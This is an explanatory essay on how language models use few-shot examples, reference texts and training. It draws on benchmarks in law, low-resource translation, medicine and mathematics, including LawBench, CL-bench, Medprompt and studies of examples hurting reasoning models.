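The researchers concluded that the models already had the necessary ability but were not using it, so the examples had not taught it to them. In one experiment they gave no examples and instead hid the parts of the image that identified the animal. Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9 to 58.8 percent, so it could often count the legs once it stopped relying on what it knew about the species.

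Another test used an ability that the models lacked, counting between 8 and 16 simple shapes. Compared with no examples, examples raised accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. The examples could steer a model towards counting but could not reliably make it count more accurately.

A legal model might behave similarly. If its weights hold both the old and the new version of a statute, a few recent cases in the prompt could steer it towards the new one. If its weights hold only the old version, the model would have to get the new rule from the cases.

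### Translating from one grammar book

The strongest evidence against the view that examples only help a model recognize the task comes from Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. Models could not have learned it in training because it has virtually no written texts, but a linguist has published a grammar of it. For the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) put that grammar in the prompt and asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate from a book in its prompt.

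Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book did the work. They separated its translated sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores measure how closely the output overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Material in the prompt | Length in words, roughly | Into Kalamang | Into English |
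|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but raised the score by about 20 points for translation both into Kalamang and into English. Adding the explanations raised the score by 3.6 points into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 into English. The model could not have produced Kalamang words just by recognising that the task was translation, so it must have taken them from the prompt. Scores showed no relation to prompt length.

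Coverage again explains the result. Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score depended on how many of the test sentences' words it contained, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond their extra words. An example containing the Kalamang word for "dog" helps with every later sentence about a dog, but a solved legal case rarely helps with other cases so directly.

*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) questions whether this separation is a fair test, since a grammar with its examples cut out may simply confuse a model. But *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, tested the components without cutting a book apart and also found that grammar excerpts helped little compared with a dictionary and translated examples.

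The benefit largely disappeared when the model already knew the language. Gemini scored 42.5 on English-to-Nepali translation both with the book's translated examples and with no examples. On Guarani-to-English translation, the examples cut the score of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.6 to 11.8. Part of that drop occurred because the model often failed to put its translation on the first line, the only line the researchers scored.

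A model's ability to use such material can also improve with training. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate using dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar excerpts in the prompt, and rewarded it for good translations. On five languages absent from that training, its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered the score to 0.09, though it worked better than the reward-based training on the languages the model had practised. The prompts mixed several kinds of material, so the gain cannot be attributed to examples alone. The gain still suggests that the results of Min and colleagues partly reflect how developers trained models at the time.

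### Where the two views agree

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a robotics survey, distinguishes three ways a model can use an example. The model can select a task it already knows, combine rules it already knows, or infer a rule that is new to it. In the theft cases, selecting means picking country A's statute from several known ones. Combining might mean applying a familiar threshold together with a familiar discount for first offenders. Inferring means working out unknown thresholds from the sentences alone.

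On both views, examples help with selection, where small models and short prompts already succeed. The views differ mainly on inference, and the evidence somewhat favours the teaching view. Large models can learn new labels from 16 examples, and a model can pick up Kalamang vocabulary from its prompt. In both cases, though, the examples contained the information needed to answer the question.

LexEval's recall questions fall outside all three categories. A model that has never learned what an article says cannot select it, build it from other articles or infer it from three unrelated ones. Both views therefore predict that three examples will not supply the missing law, however well the model learns from them.

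## Supplying the knowledge as text instead of as examples

The text of a statutory article can give a model the law that three unrelated example cases leave out, if the prompt contains the right text and the model uses it.

### A statute added to the prompt

LawBench tests this directly with two tasks. In the first, a model reads the facts of a criminal case, the charge and the number of the applicable article, and predicts the prison term. The second adds the text of the article, which gives the range of permitted terms. Fei and colleagues used 500 cases and left out death sentences and life imprisonment. The score depends on the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and actual terms, so doubling the error from 2 months to 4 lowers the score as much as doubling it from 20 to 40.

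They ran both tasks with and without one solved example, so the results show what each kind of help did, alone and together (scores out of 100):

| Model | Neither | Article text | One example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.62 | 81.91 | 83.21 | 82.74 |
| ChatGPT | 78.75 | 76.84 | 77.12 | 73.72 |
| Qwen-Chat (7B) | 76.74 | 77.19 | 78.47 | 73.92 |
| InternLM-Chat-8K (7B) | 63.21 | 67.20 | 67.74 | 71.10 |
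| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.23 | 75.52 | 78.95 | 79.00 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 76.18 | 73.57 | 74.31 | 73.01 |

Adding the article lowered the scores of four of the six models. GPT-4's loss of 0.7 points may be due to chance, but a model might be expected to improve when its prompt includes the permitted range. Only InternLM clearly improved, by 4.0 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that most models could not use the article effectively, and doubt that simple retrieval would help them. Their test favors retrieval because the prompt always contains the right article.

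The text may have had little to add, though. An article that allows three to ten years does not specify which cases get four and which get nine. GPT-4 scored only 15.4 out of 100 when asked to recite the articles, but it may have learned the usual sentence for a theft without memorizing the wording. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit, because the program looks for numbers followed by the Chinese word for "month" or "year" and could misread a reply that quotes the legal range before giving a prediction.

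The solved example did slightly better than the article, raising four of the six scores. The effect of combining them varied by model. InternLM gained 7.9 points with both, close to the sum of the separate gains. Qwen-Chat gained a little from each alone but lost 2.8 points with both, and ChatGPT lost 5.0. The example in the combined prompt includes its own article, so some models may have confused the two articles' ranges.

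Giving the models of 2023 the exact legal provision helped no more than giving them a solved case, and neither helped much. This doesn't settle whether text can supply missing knowledge, because nobody knows how much of the legal knowledge the models lacked.

### Documents that models had not learned

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, designed CL-bench to remove that doubt. They had experts write 500 documents or sets of documents, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country with its own precedents. Others are altered versions of real material, or come from sources so recent or obscure that a model is unlikely to have learned them. An expert spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

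Ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 percent of a random sample of 1,000 tasks.

The rise from 0.9 to 23.7 percent can only come from the documents, so text in a prompt can give a model knowledge it lacks. But the model still failed about three in four tasks, even though the prompt contained everything it needed.

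The scoring makes both figures look low. Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, explains that a task counts as solved only if the response passes every one. Suppose a model meets each requirement with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17

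or about the average score on the benchmark. A model that meets 75 percent of the requirements would solve 0.8 percent of the tasks, about what GPT-5.1 managed without the documents. Real requirements tend to fail together, so these shares are only illustrations, but they show that a score of 17 percent is compatible with answers that are mostly right. *ContextGuard* (2026), which tries to improve scores on the benchmark, makes the same point: a model can follow the main line of reasoning and fail on a few scattered requirements.

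In one such failure, the context documents the software of a fictional drone delivery service, and the user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods, using a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the command does not exist. But its alternative plan left out the documented request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or destination. It met two of the four requirements and scored zero. A dispatcher would also have found the plan unusable, so strict scoring seems fair. It seems harsher for GPT-5.2, which calculated the correct angle for an electron entering a magnetic field but failed because it did not explain an assumption or state the units of its position variables.

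GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Two other models agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time, and humans who checked 100 answers found its grading more than 90 percent accurate. If these figures refer to whole answers, grading errors could still be large compared with a solving rate of 17 percent, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

### Stated rules and unstated ones

The four kinds of task differ in what the model has to do with the text (percent solved):

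| Kind of context | Average input, tokens | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as law or finance | 8,300 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 13.6 |
| Systems of rules | 12,200 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Procedures and manuals | 8,500 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 14.2 |
| Data and simulations | 16,700 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 8.0 |

In the first three rows, the text states what the model must apply. In the last row, the model often has to work out a law from measurements, which is closer to learning from examples, and the ten models averaged only 11.8 percent. This suggests that models apply written rules more easily than they infer unwritten ones. The last row also has the longest inputs, so length may account for part of the difference.

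The benchmark contains two kinds of legal task. In one, the context was a set of regulations, and the model had to find and apply the right provision. Every model solved more than 29 percent of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent. In the other, the model had to advise on a complex situation by weighing evidence and legal principles. Scores on these tasks were much lower, by more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max.

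Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models solved about 25 to 35 percent of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10 percent with contexts above 32,000, where GPT-5.1 scored highest at 16.2 percent. The long contexts are different documents with different tasks, which may be harder, so this is not a controlled test of length.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into types, and one answer could have several. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3 percent ignored something in the context, 61.5 percent misapplied something in it, and 35.3 percent broke format instructions. Examples are best at showing the form of an answer, so one or two might prevent some of those format errors, but Dou and colleagues did not test this.

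*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 requirements to their sources. Of these, 71.6 percent were explicit declarations in the task or context, and only 2.0 percent were implicit in an example. Models still missed the information, although it was nearly always stated in plain words. Twelve existing methods for improving models' answers gained little over giving the models the whole context.

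Some of the knowledge may not be new to the models. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) roughly audited the 500 contexts and classified 277 of them (55.4 percent) as public documents, some of which a model might have read in training. But GPT-5.1 scored only 0.9 percent without the contexts, so it could rarely answer from memory. Possible exposure in training therefore casts more doubt on calling the knowledge new than on the result.

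Progress since February has been slow. 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that in July 2026 Tencent published scores of 23.8 percent for its new model Hy3 and 24.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8's score is 1.1 points above GPT-5.1's. Tencent trained Hy3 and helped write the benchmark, so outside confirmation matters more for Hy3's score than for the others. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8, and they may score higher.

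### How many examples a description is worth

CL-bench does not compare a written rule with solved cases. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) offers a way to make that comparison by counting how many examples a description can replace. If a model makes the same average error with a description and two examples as with twelve examples and no description, the description replaces ten examples.

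A description's usefulness depends on its specificity and its reliability. Specificity is how little the description leaves open. A step-by-step workflow is much more specific than "Write this report as an accountant," which leaves almost everything open. Reliability is the probability that the description is about the right task, since an instruction may be out of date or meant for something else.

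The simplest case in the study is a guessing game. A hidden process produces numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. The model sees a few of these numbers and predicts the next. The prompt may add that the mean itself came from a normal distribution centred on 510, with a standard deviation of 30. Information in this setting goes by the inverse square of the standard deviation, so the sentence is worth

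60² / 30² = 4 examples

Suppose the model has also seen two numbers that average 570. The best prediction gives the sentence a weight of four and the numbers a weight of two:

(4 × 510 + 2 × 570) / 6 = 530

If the description had a standard deviation of 10 instead, it would be worth 36 examples and the best prediction would be about 513.

### Why a small chance of error costs so much

This calculation assumes that the description is right. To see what happens when it may not be, Nguyen and colleagues used a task with five hidden numbers, the weights in a formula that turns five inputs into one output. Each example shows a set of inputs and the resulting output, with some noise. The description states all five weights. If the prompt contains no examples, the lowest possible error is

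error = d × [(1 − p²) τ₀² + p² τ²]

Here d is the number of weights, p is the description's reliability, τ₀² is the variance of each weight when there is no description, and τ is the typical distance between a true weight and the stated one when the description is relevant. In the study's illustration, d is 5, τ₀² is 10 and τ is 0.1:

| Description | Error without examples | Worth in examples |
|---|---|---|
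| None | 50 | 0 |
| Always about the right task | 0.05 | about 106 |
| About the right task nine times in ten | 9.54 | about 4.7 |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description is irrelevant, it is worth fewer than five examples instead of 106. Making the description more exact hardly helps, because even with perfect stated weights (τ = 0) the error would be 5 × 0.19 × 10 = 9.5.

This floor exists because a predictor cannot tell from a prompt without examples whether the description applies. The best it can do is follow the description at nine tenths of its strength. This adds a little error when the description is right, but about 95 percent of the remaining error comes from the one case in ten in which it is wrong. Any reliability below 100 percent produces such a floor, though higher reliability lowers it.

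Examples lift the cap because they let the predictor check the description. After 100 examples, the 90-percent-reliable description is worth another 83.5 examples, not far below the 103 for a fully reliable one. A vague but reliable description can also be worth 4.7 examples at first, but its worth drops to 0.45 after 100 examples because it contains little information.

The model of error is harsher than many real situations, because a lawyer or a language model can see that an article on fraud does not fit a shoplifting case. But nothing in a superseded version of the theft article shows that it is out of date, so the cap fairly describes that kind of mistake.

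### What reasoning changes

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models use descriptions as well as is mathematically possible. They gave six models the guessing game, with 200 different hidden means, and compared each model's errors with those of an ideal predictor that had the same information. They ran five of the models both with and without reasoning.

A description that should be worth 36 examples gave the ideal predictor a benefit equal to 34.6 examples. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of that benefit. The models had the information but gave it too little weight. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, made errors almost as small as the ideal predictor's. Even with reasoning, the small open model gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did clearly worse than the ideal predictor when it had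 a single example.

To check that the models used the stated precision rather than just copying a good number, the researchers kept the accurate descriptions but labelled them as much less precise. For three of the models, the benefit fell to the equivalent of 11 to 14 examples, close to the ideal predictor's 13.7.

In a further test, the prompt warned that the description had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, which lowered the ideal benefit to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that benefit with reasoning, but without reasoning their benefit was only about one example. Nearly all the ideal benefit came from noticing when the examples contradicted the description. A predictor that kept 90 percent trust in the description, whatever the examples showed, would have had a benefit of only 0.3 examples.

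These prompts give numbers for how precise and reliable the description is, which no statute or office manual does. Judging reliability from the wording of a real document is probably much harder. The result still bears on LawBench, whose models answered in 2023 without the long reasoning that current models use, which may partly explain why they did not gain from the article. CL-bench suggests that reasoning has a smaller effect on realistic documents, since raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by only 2.5 points, from 21.2 to 23.7.

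### Examples against explanations

In the description study, written rules seem to work better than examples, whereas in the Kalamang experiments, translated sentences helped more than the grammar's explanations. The results are compatible because the grammar was, in the study's terms, a partial description. It covered how words combine but left out most of the vocabulary, and a translator gains little from knowing where a word goes without knowing the word.

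Nguyen and colleagues calculated how many examples such a description is worth. If it fixes three of the five weights and leaves two open, it is worth only 3.2 examples at first, because the two open weights cause nearly all the error. After 100 examples have determined those two, the description is worth another 44.0. A partial rule and a set of solved cases can therefore be worth more together than their separate results suggest, if the cases determine what the rule leaves open.

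In sentencing, the statute fixes the range, and past decisions show where in the range a case usually falls. LawBench gave models only one example with the article, which is far too few to show how a court usually sentences. A fairer test would add ten or twenty decisions under the same article and use a current reasoning model.

### Retrieval

Retrieval has the strengths and weaknesses of any reference text, and the search can also return the wrong passage or miss the right one. LawBench's article test and CL-bench both give the model the right material, so their scores show how well models use text after a successful search.

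A search can also help by shortening the input. If it picks the relevant 3,000 tokens out of a 40,000-token regulation, the model works at a length where CL-bench scores were several times higher. The gain from shortening the input is unknown, though, because the short contexts in CL-bench may have come with easier tasks.

Fei and colleagues give three reasons for storing legal knowledge in a model's weights as well as retrieving it. First, no search reliably finds the right provision. Second, complicated questions need more provisions than a search is likely to find, and the model has to know the basic concepts to connect them. Third, answering from the weights is faster. The second reason is the most likely to last, because a model cannot search for a doctrine it does not know is relevant.

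### Further training

Training can put professional knowledge into a model's weights, but the evidence from LawBench is mixed. Fei and colleagues compared three legally trained models with their general-purpose versions. Legal training consistently improved the models and reduced the number of replies that the scoring program could not read. Two of the models had known very little law beforehand and improved greatly on recall. But general models still ranked highest, because most legal models started from a weak base.

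Fuzi-Mingcha shows how uneven the gains can be. It scored 25.2 for reciting articles of law, against GPT-4's 15.4, and 55.9 for naming the charge, against 42.0. But on multiple-choice questions about basic legal knowledge, it scored 7.8 percent and GPT-4 scored 55.2. Guessing would score much higher than 7.8 percent, so Fuzi-Mingcha was probably failing to answer in the required form. Its score for naming the charge is also doubtful, because the cases come from a public collection and may have been in its training data. Fei and colleagues suspect that it was trained on the data for another task, also from a public collection, on which it scored 97.6 while the other models stayed below 65.

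Brief training is a poor way to teach a model particular facts, as Niu and colleagues' experiment with made-up words showed. The large gains came from training on the scale of LegalOne.

A more promising use of training may be to teach a model to read better. *Context-CoT* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on worked examples of reasoning from a supplied text. Its CL-bench score rose from 9.06 to 12.85 percent, or about 72 more tasks solved. Training on the answers alone helped only slightly. Training on reasoning written by a model that had already seen the answer lowered the score, perhaps because that model was justifying the answer instead of working it out from the text.

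*Learning to Learn from Context* trained a model on altered versions of public documents, but most of the gain came on fictional contexts. On public documents, the score rose from 9.0 to 14.1 percent after both stages of training. The model could not have memorised the fictional contexts, so it must have become better at using text in general. Šnajdr and colleagues found something similar for translation into languages that their model had not practised.

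Training of this kind complements reference text, because it helps only when the prompt contains a text to read. Its benefit also lasts longer than that of inserted facts. When a statute is amended, a memorised article becomes wrong, but the skill of applying whichever article is in the prompt remains useful.

### Choosing a route for professional work

For rules that change often, such as tax rates or drug dosages, the prompt should include the current text and its date. Retrieval becomes useful when the rules are too long to include in full. A model trained on last year's rules is a risk, and so are old examples, because cases decided under the previous version contradict the new text. The models in the description study relied less on a description that the examples contradicted. That is sensible when the description is wrong, but when the cases are out of date, it would lead a model to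 rely less on a correct statute. A firm that amends the rule in a prompt should therefore replace the solved cases at the same time, even if it has to invent new ones.

House style is easier to show than to describe. An instruction to write formally and concisely omits nearly everything that distinguishes one firm's letters from another's, so in the study's terms it is unspecific and equivalent to only a few examples. Two or three past letters show the greeting, the length, the paragraph numbering and how the firm usually declines a request. Exact requirements, such as a mandatory disclaimer, should still be in the instructions, because a model may not recognise them as compulsory from examples alone. Training on past letters makes sense only for a firm that produces very many of them and runs its own model.

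Tacit judgement is the hardest kind of knowledge to supply. An experienced judge knows which thefts deserve four years and which deserve nine but can't state the rule, so no reference text can contain it. Models did much worse at legal advice than at applying provisions, even when given all the relevant material. Past decisions do contain such judgement, but three of them hold very little of it. A lawyer who has a few dozen can put the statute in the prompt along with the decisions closest to the new case. If there are thousands, training the model on them is probably better, as the comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests. Either way, the model learns what the judges did, including any bias in their decisions.

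## Why stronger and reasoning-trained models respond differently to examples

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether better models still need examples comes from medicine. Largely the same team at Microsoft gave solved examples to GPT-4 in 2023 and to OpenAI's first reasoning model a year later. The examples raised GPT-4's score but lowered the reasoning model's.

### Medprompt and its follow-up

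Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, wanted specialist performance from GPT-4 without training it on medicine. Their main test, MedQA, has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their method, Medprompt, has three components:

- Similar examples: a program turns every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the five solved practice questions closest to the new one.
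- Reasoning by the model itself: before the test, GPT-4 works through each practice question step by step. If it ends on a wrong answer, the program discards that question.
- Voting: GPT-4 answers each exam question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the commonest answer wins. This offsets any preference for, say, option A.

With all three, GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent. When the researchers added the components one after another, the written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and the examples and the voting contributed 2.2 points each. They point out that a different order would have produced a different split. Using 20 examples and 11 votes added another 0.4 points, or about five questions.

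The reasoning in the examples mattered more than the writer's expertise. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8 percent with reasoning written by clinicians and 86.9 percent with its own. Clinicians presumably know more medicine, so the 3.1-point gain probably did not come from medical facts in the examples. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which may have suited it better.

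Medprompt also scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a plain zero-shot prompt on eight exams outside the main medical set, including law, accounting and nursing. That gain came from the whole method, so it shows little about the effect of the examples alone.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, repeated the exercise with o1-preview, the reasoning model. The scores on MedQA were (percent correct):

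| Model | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first release | No examples | 78.9 |
| GPT-4, first release | Five examples | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Medprompt | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | about 88 |
| GPT-4o | Medprompt | about 92 |
| o1-preview | No examples | 96.0 |

The increase from 81.4 to 90.2 percent overstates Medprompt's effect because the two scores come from different versions of GPT-4. The GPT-4o rows are a fairer comparison, and they show that a stronger model without built-in reasoning still gained from examples.

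Five examples lowered o1-preview's score. Nori and colleagues call the decrease significant but give its size only in a chart, with error bars of one standard deviation across three runs. A different set of five examples might have changed the score by more than this variation between runs. Across the other medical tests, examples had mixed effects and lowered scores on average, while voting raised scores on every test.

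The researchers suggest, but did not test, that several similar examples may have confused the model. Their published template leaves space for a single letter after each question, so the five examples apparently showed answers with no reasoning. In a separate experiment, o1-preview scored higher when the prompt asked it to take its time than when the prompt asked for a quick reply. Examples that give only a letter may have had the same effect as asking for a quick reply. The 2024 result is therefore not evidence about examples that contain good reasoning.

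### Worked reasoning as examples

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, stopped using examples in its own evaluations out of concern that they hurt such models. One possible reason for the harm was that the usual examples dated from the time of weaker models and contained poorer reasoning than a reasoning model writes unaided. To address this, *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later took its examples from a collection of 114,000 problems with long, high-quality solutions, choosing the ones most similar to each test question.

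They tested five open models, three small ones from the Qwen3 family and two that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. The tests were AIME 2025, a competition of 30 hard mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every model did worse with examples on both tests (fall in accuracy):

| Test | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6 to 16 | up to 35 |
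| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 | 4 to 8 |

The figures are probably percentage points, since the paper uses a percent sign for point differences elsewhere. The larger distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, also declined.

To locate the harm, Wang and colleagues split a reasoning model's output into the reasoning z and the answer y. For a question x and a set of examples D,

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

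The examples can harm the model's reasoning or the answer it draws from that reasoning. Wang and colleagues then read through failures and proposed two mechanisms.

They call one of them semantic misleading, where the question is worded so much like an example that the model treats the two as the same problem. In their illustration, the question asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The example split the same digits into two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. The model carried over the idea of two groups adding up to about 18 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

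That conclusion happens to be right. The eight digits sum to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be 0 or 22. It can't be 22, because four different digits would then have to sum to 7, and the smallest possible sum is 10. The model may still have gone wrong later, for instance by failing to require an even last digit, but the case is poor evidence that copying from the example caused the error.

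The other mechanism is a failure to transfer strategy, in which the model does not apply a useful method that the example contains. The illustration of this mechanism is more convincing. The problem is to count the ways to choose chairs for eight people in a row of 16 so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example listed every adjacent pair to forbid certain combinations, and the same listing would have helped with the chairs. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which gives 9 ways to choose the chairs rather than the correct 2,907.

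Wang and colleagues illustrate both mechanisms with chosen cases, so they don't measure how much of the loss each one causes. Their test settings suggest another cause. The software limited each model to about 32,000 tokens of text, and the example solutions for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens of reasoning plus 751 of final answer. Three such examples take up nearly 21,000 tokens and leave about 11,000 for the model's own reasoning, less than the longest example solution. GPQA's example solutions were half as long, and the losses there were much smaller. Repeating the tests with a higher limit would show how much of the loss came from models running out of room.

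### Turning examples into advice

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose hiding the examples from the model when it writes its final answer. In a simple version, the model reads one example and writes its reasoning for the new question. The example is then deleted, and the model answers from the question and its reasoning alone. This version did better than an ordinary one-example prompt but worse than a prompt with no examples.

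The full version, Insight-to-Solve or I2S, goes through three steps:

1. The model compares the example question with the new one and lists similarities and differences.
2. It reads the example's solution and extracts the strategies likely to carry over.
3. It solves the new question with those notes, without seeing the example's solution.

An extended version, I2S+, then has the model look for errors in its reasoning and revise it several times.

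Both versions beat a single direct answer, but they also call the model more often. A fairer baseline is to have the model answer repeatedly without examples and take the majority vote. Wang and colleagues ran that comparison, with 3 votes against I2S and 32 against I2S+ (percent correct):

| Model and test | One direct answer | 3 votes | I2S | 32 votes | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
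| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

On GPQA, I2S beats voting over three answers by a negligible 0.1 or 0.2 points. On AIME it leads by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and I2S+ trails voting over 32 answers on all three models. I2S does stop examples from lowering accuracy, but voting without examples provides most of the same gain over a direct answer. GPT-4.1, a commercial model that does not reason before answering, gained more, with I2S raising its AIME score from 34 to 48 percent. The method's three steps make such a model write out its thinking, so much of that gain may have little to do with the example.

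### Studies in which examples help reasoning models

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with some of the same models. They tested seven open reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks. In 72 percent of comparisons, accuracy rose when they added five worked examples or the instruction "Let's think step by step". They also varied the number of examples on AIME 2024 (percent correct):

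| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.0 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The zero-shot scores here are implausibly low. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 percent, compared with 42.0 percent on the following year's exam in *From Harm to Help*. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 percent here and 50.0 percent there. One year's problems can be harder than another's, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

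The prompt is the likely cause. Ge and colleagues gave these models the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer", instead of the chat format used in normal conversation. Many replies then contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while others kept repeating themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model second-guessed itself (for example, "Wait, let me check") an average of 414 times per AIME problem, and five examples cut that to 2.6. The examples seem to have made up for a prompt that was not getting the models to reason properly.

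One model in the study supports this reading. Ge and colleagues labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it scored 36.7 percent on AIME 2024 without examples, far above the others. Five examples lowered that to 23.3 percent. They also lowered its scores on another competition, from 62.5 to 50.0, and on school mathematics problems, from 78.2 to 69.1, but raised its score on questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, by 21.9 points. Worked examples mostly hurt where the model was already working well, as Wang and colleagues found.

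The length of the example solutions also matters. Ge and colleagues used short ones, and the correct replies clustered around 100 tokens of reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a large base model, describes the same effect. On MATH-500, longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised scores. On harder problems, the examples could hold the model's reasoning to a fixed length, so the developers left them out to let the length vary. But two other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse on those problems without examples.

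Tests on the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) covers GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The models had to work out positions in an invented network whose points are named after fruit. Their scores improved substantially as the number of examples rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 percent. So recent commercial models can still learn a lot from examples when the task is new to them. But the researchers switched reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini, and capped replies at 16 tokens.

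It is hard to find published comparisons of how this year's best models, with reasoning on, answer legal or medical questions with and without examples, and there may be none. The most direct evidence on professional questions is still o1-preview's result from 2024.

### What the developers advise

OpenAI advises trying its reasoning models without examples first. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, the company also tells users to keep instructions short and to drop the phrase "think step by step", because these models already reason that way. OpenAI also recommends including only the most relevant documents, so that the model does not overcomplicate its answer. The developer Simon Willison, who quotes this recommendation, infers that o1 and o3 may be a poor choice for retrieval.

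Anthropic is more favourable to examples, though less than it used to be. Its earlier guide, *Multishot prompting*, said "More examples = better performance, especially for complex tasks." Its current guide recommends a few examples, varied enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. *Best practices for prompt engineering*, also from Anthropic, adds that examples are not always necessary and that newer Claude models are very sensitive to their details.

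OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice conflicts less than it appears to, because OpenAI's warning is about models that reason before they answer, while Anthropic's recommendation is mainly about format, tone and structure. Neither guide includes the measurements behind its advice.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Larger models seem less easily misled by bad examples, but size is a less reliable guide to whether a model will gain from good ones. On LexEval, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained from examples where the 7-billion one lost, and small models were usually more sensitive to altered examples. But in the Hong Kong tests, the small Yi-1.5-9B-Chat improved almost steadily while GPT-4o did not, and the 32-billion-parameter model in *From Harm to Help* declined along with the small ones.

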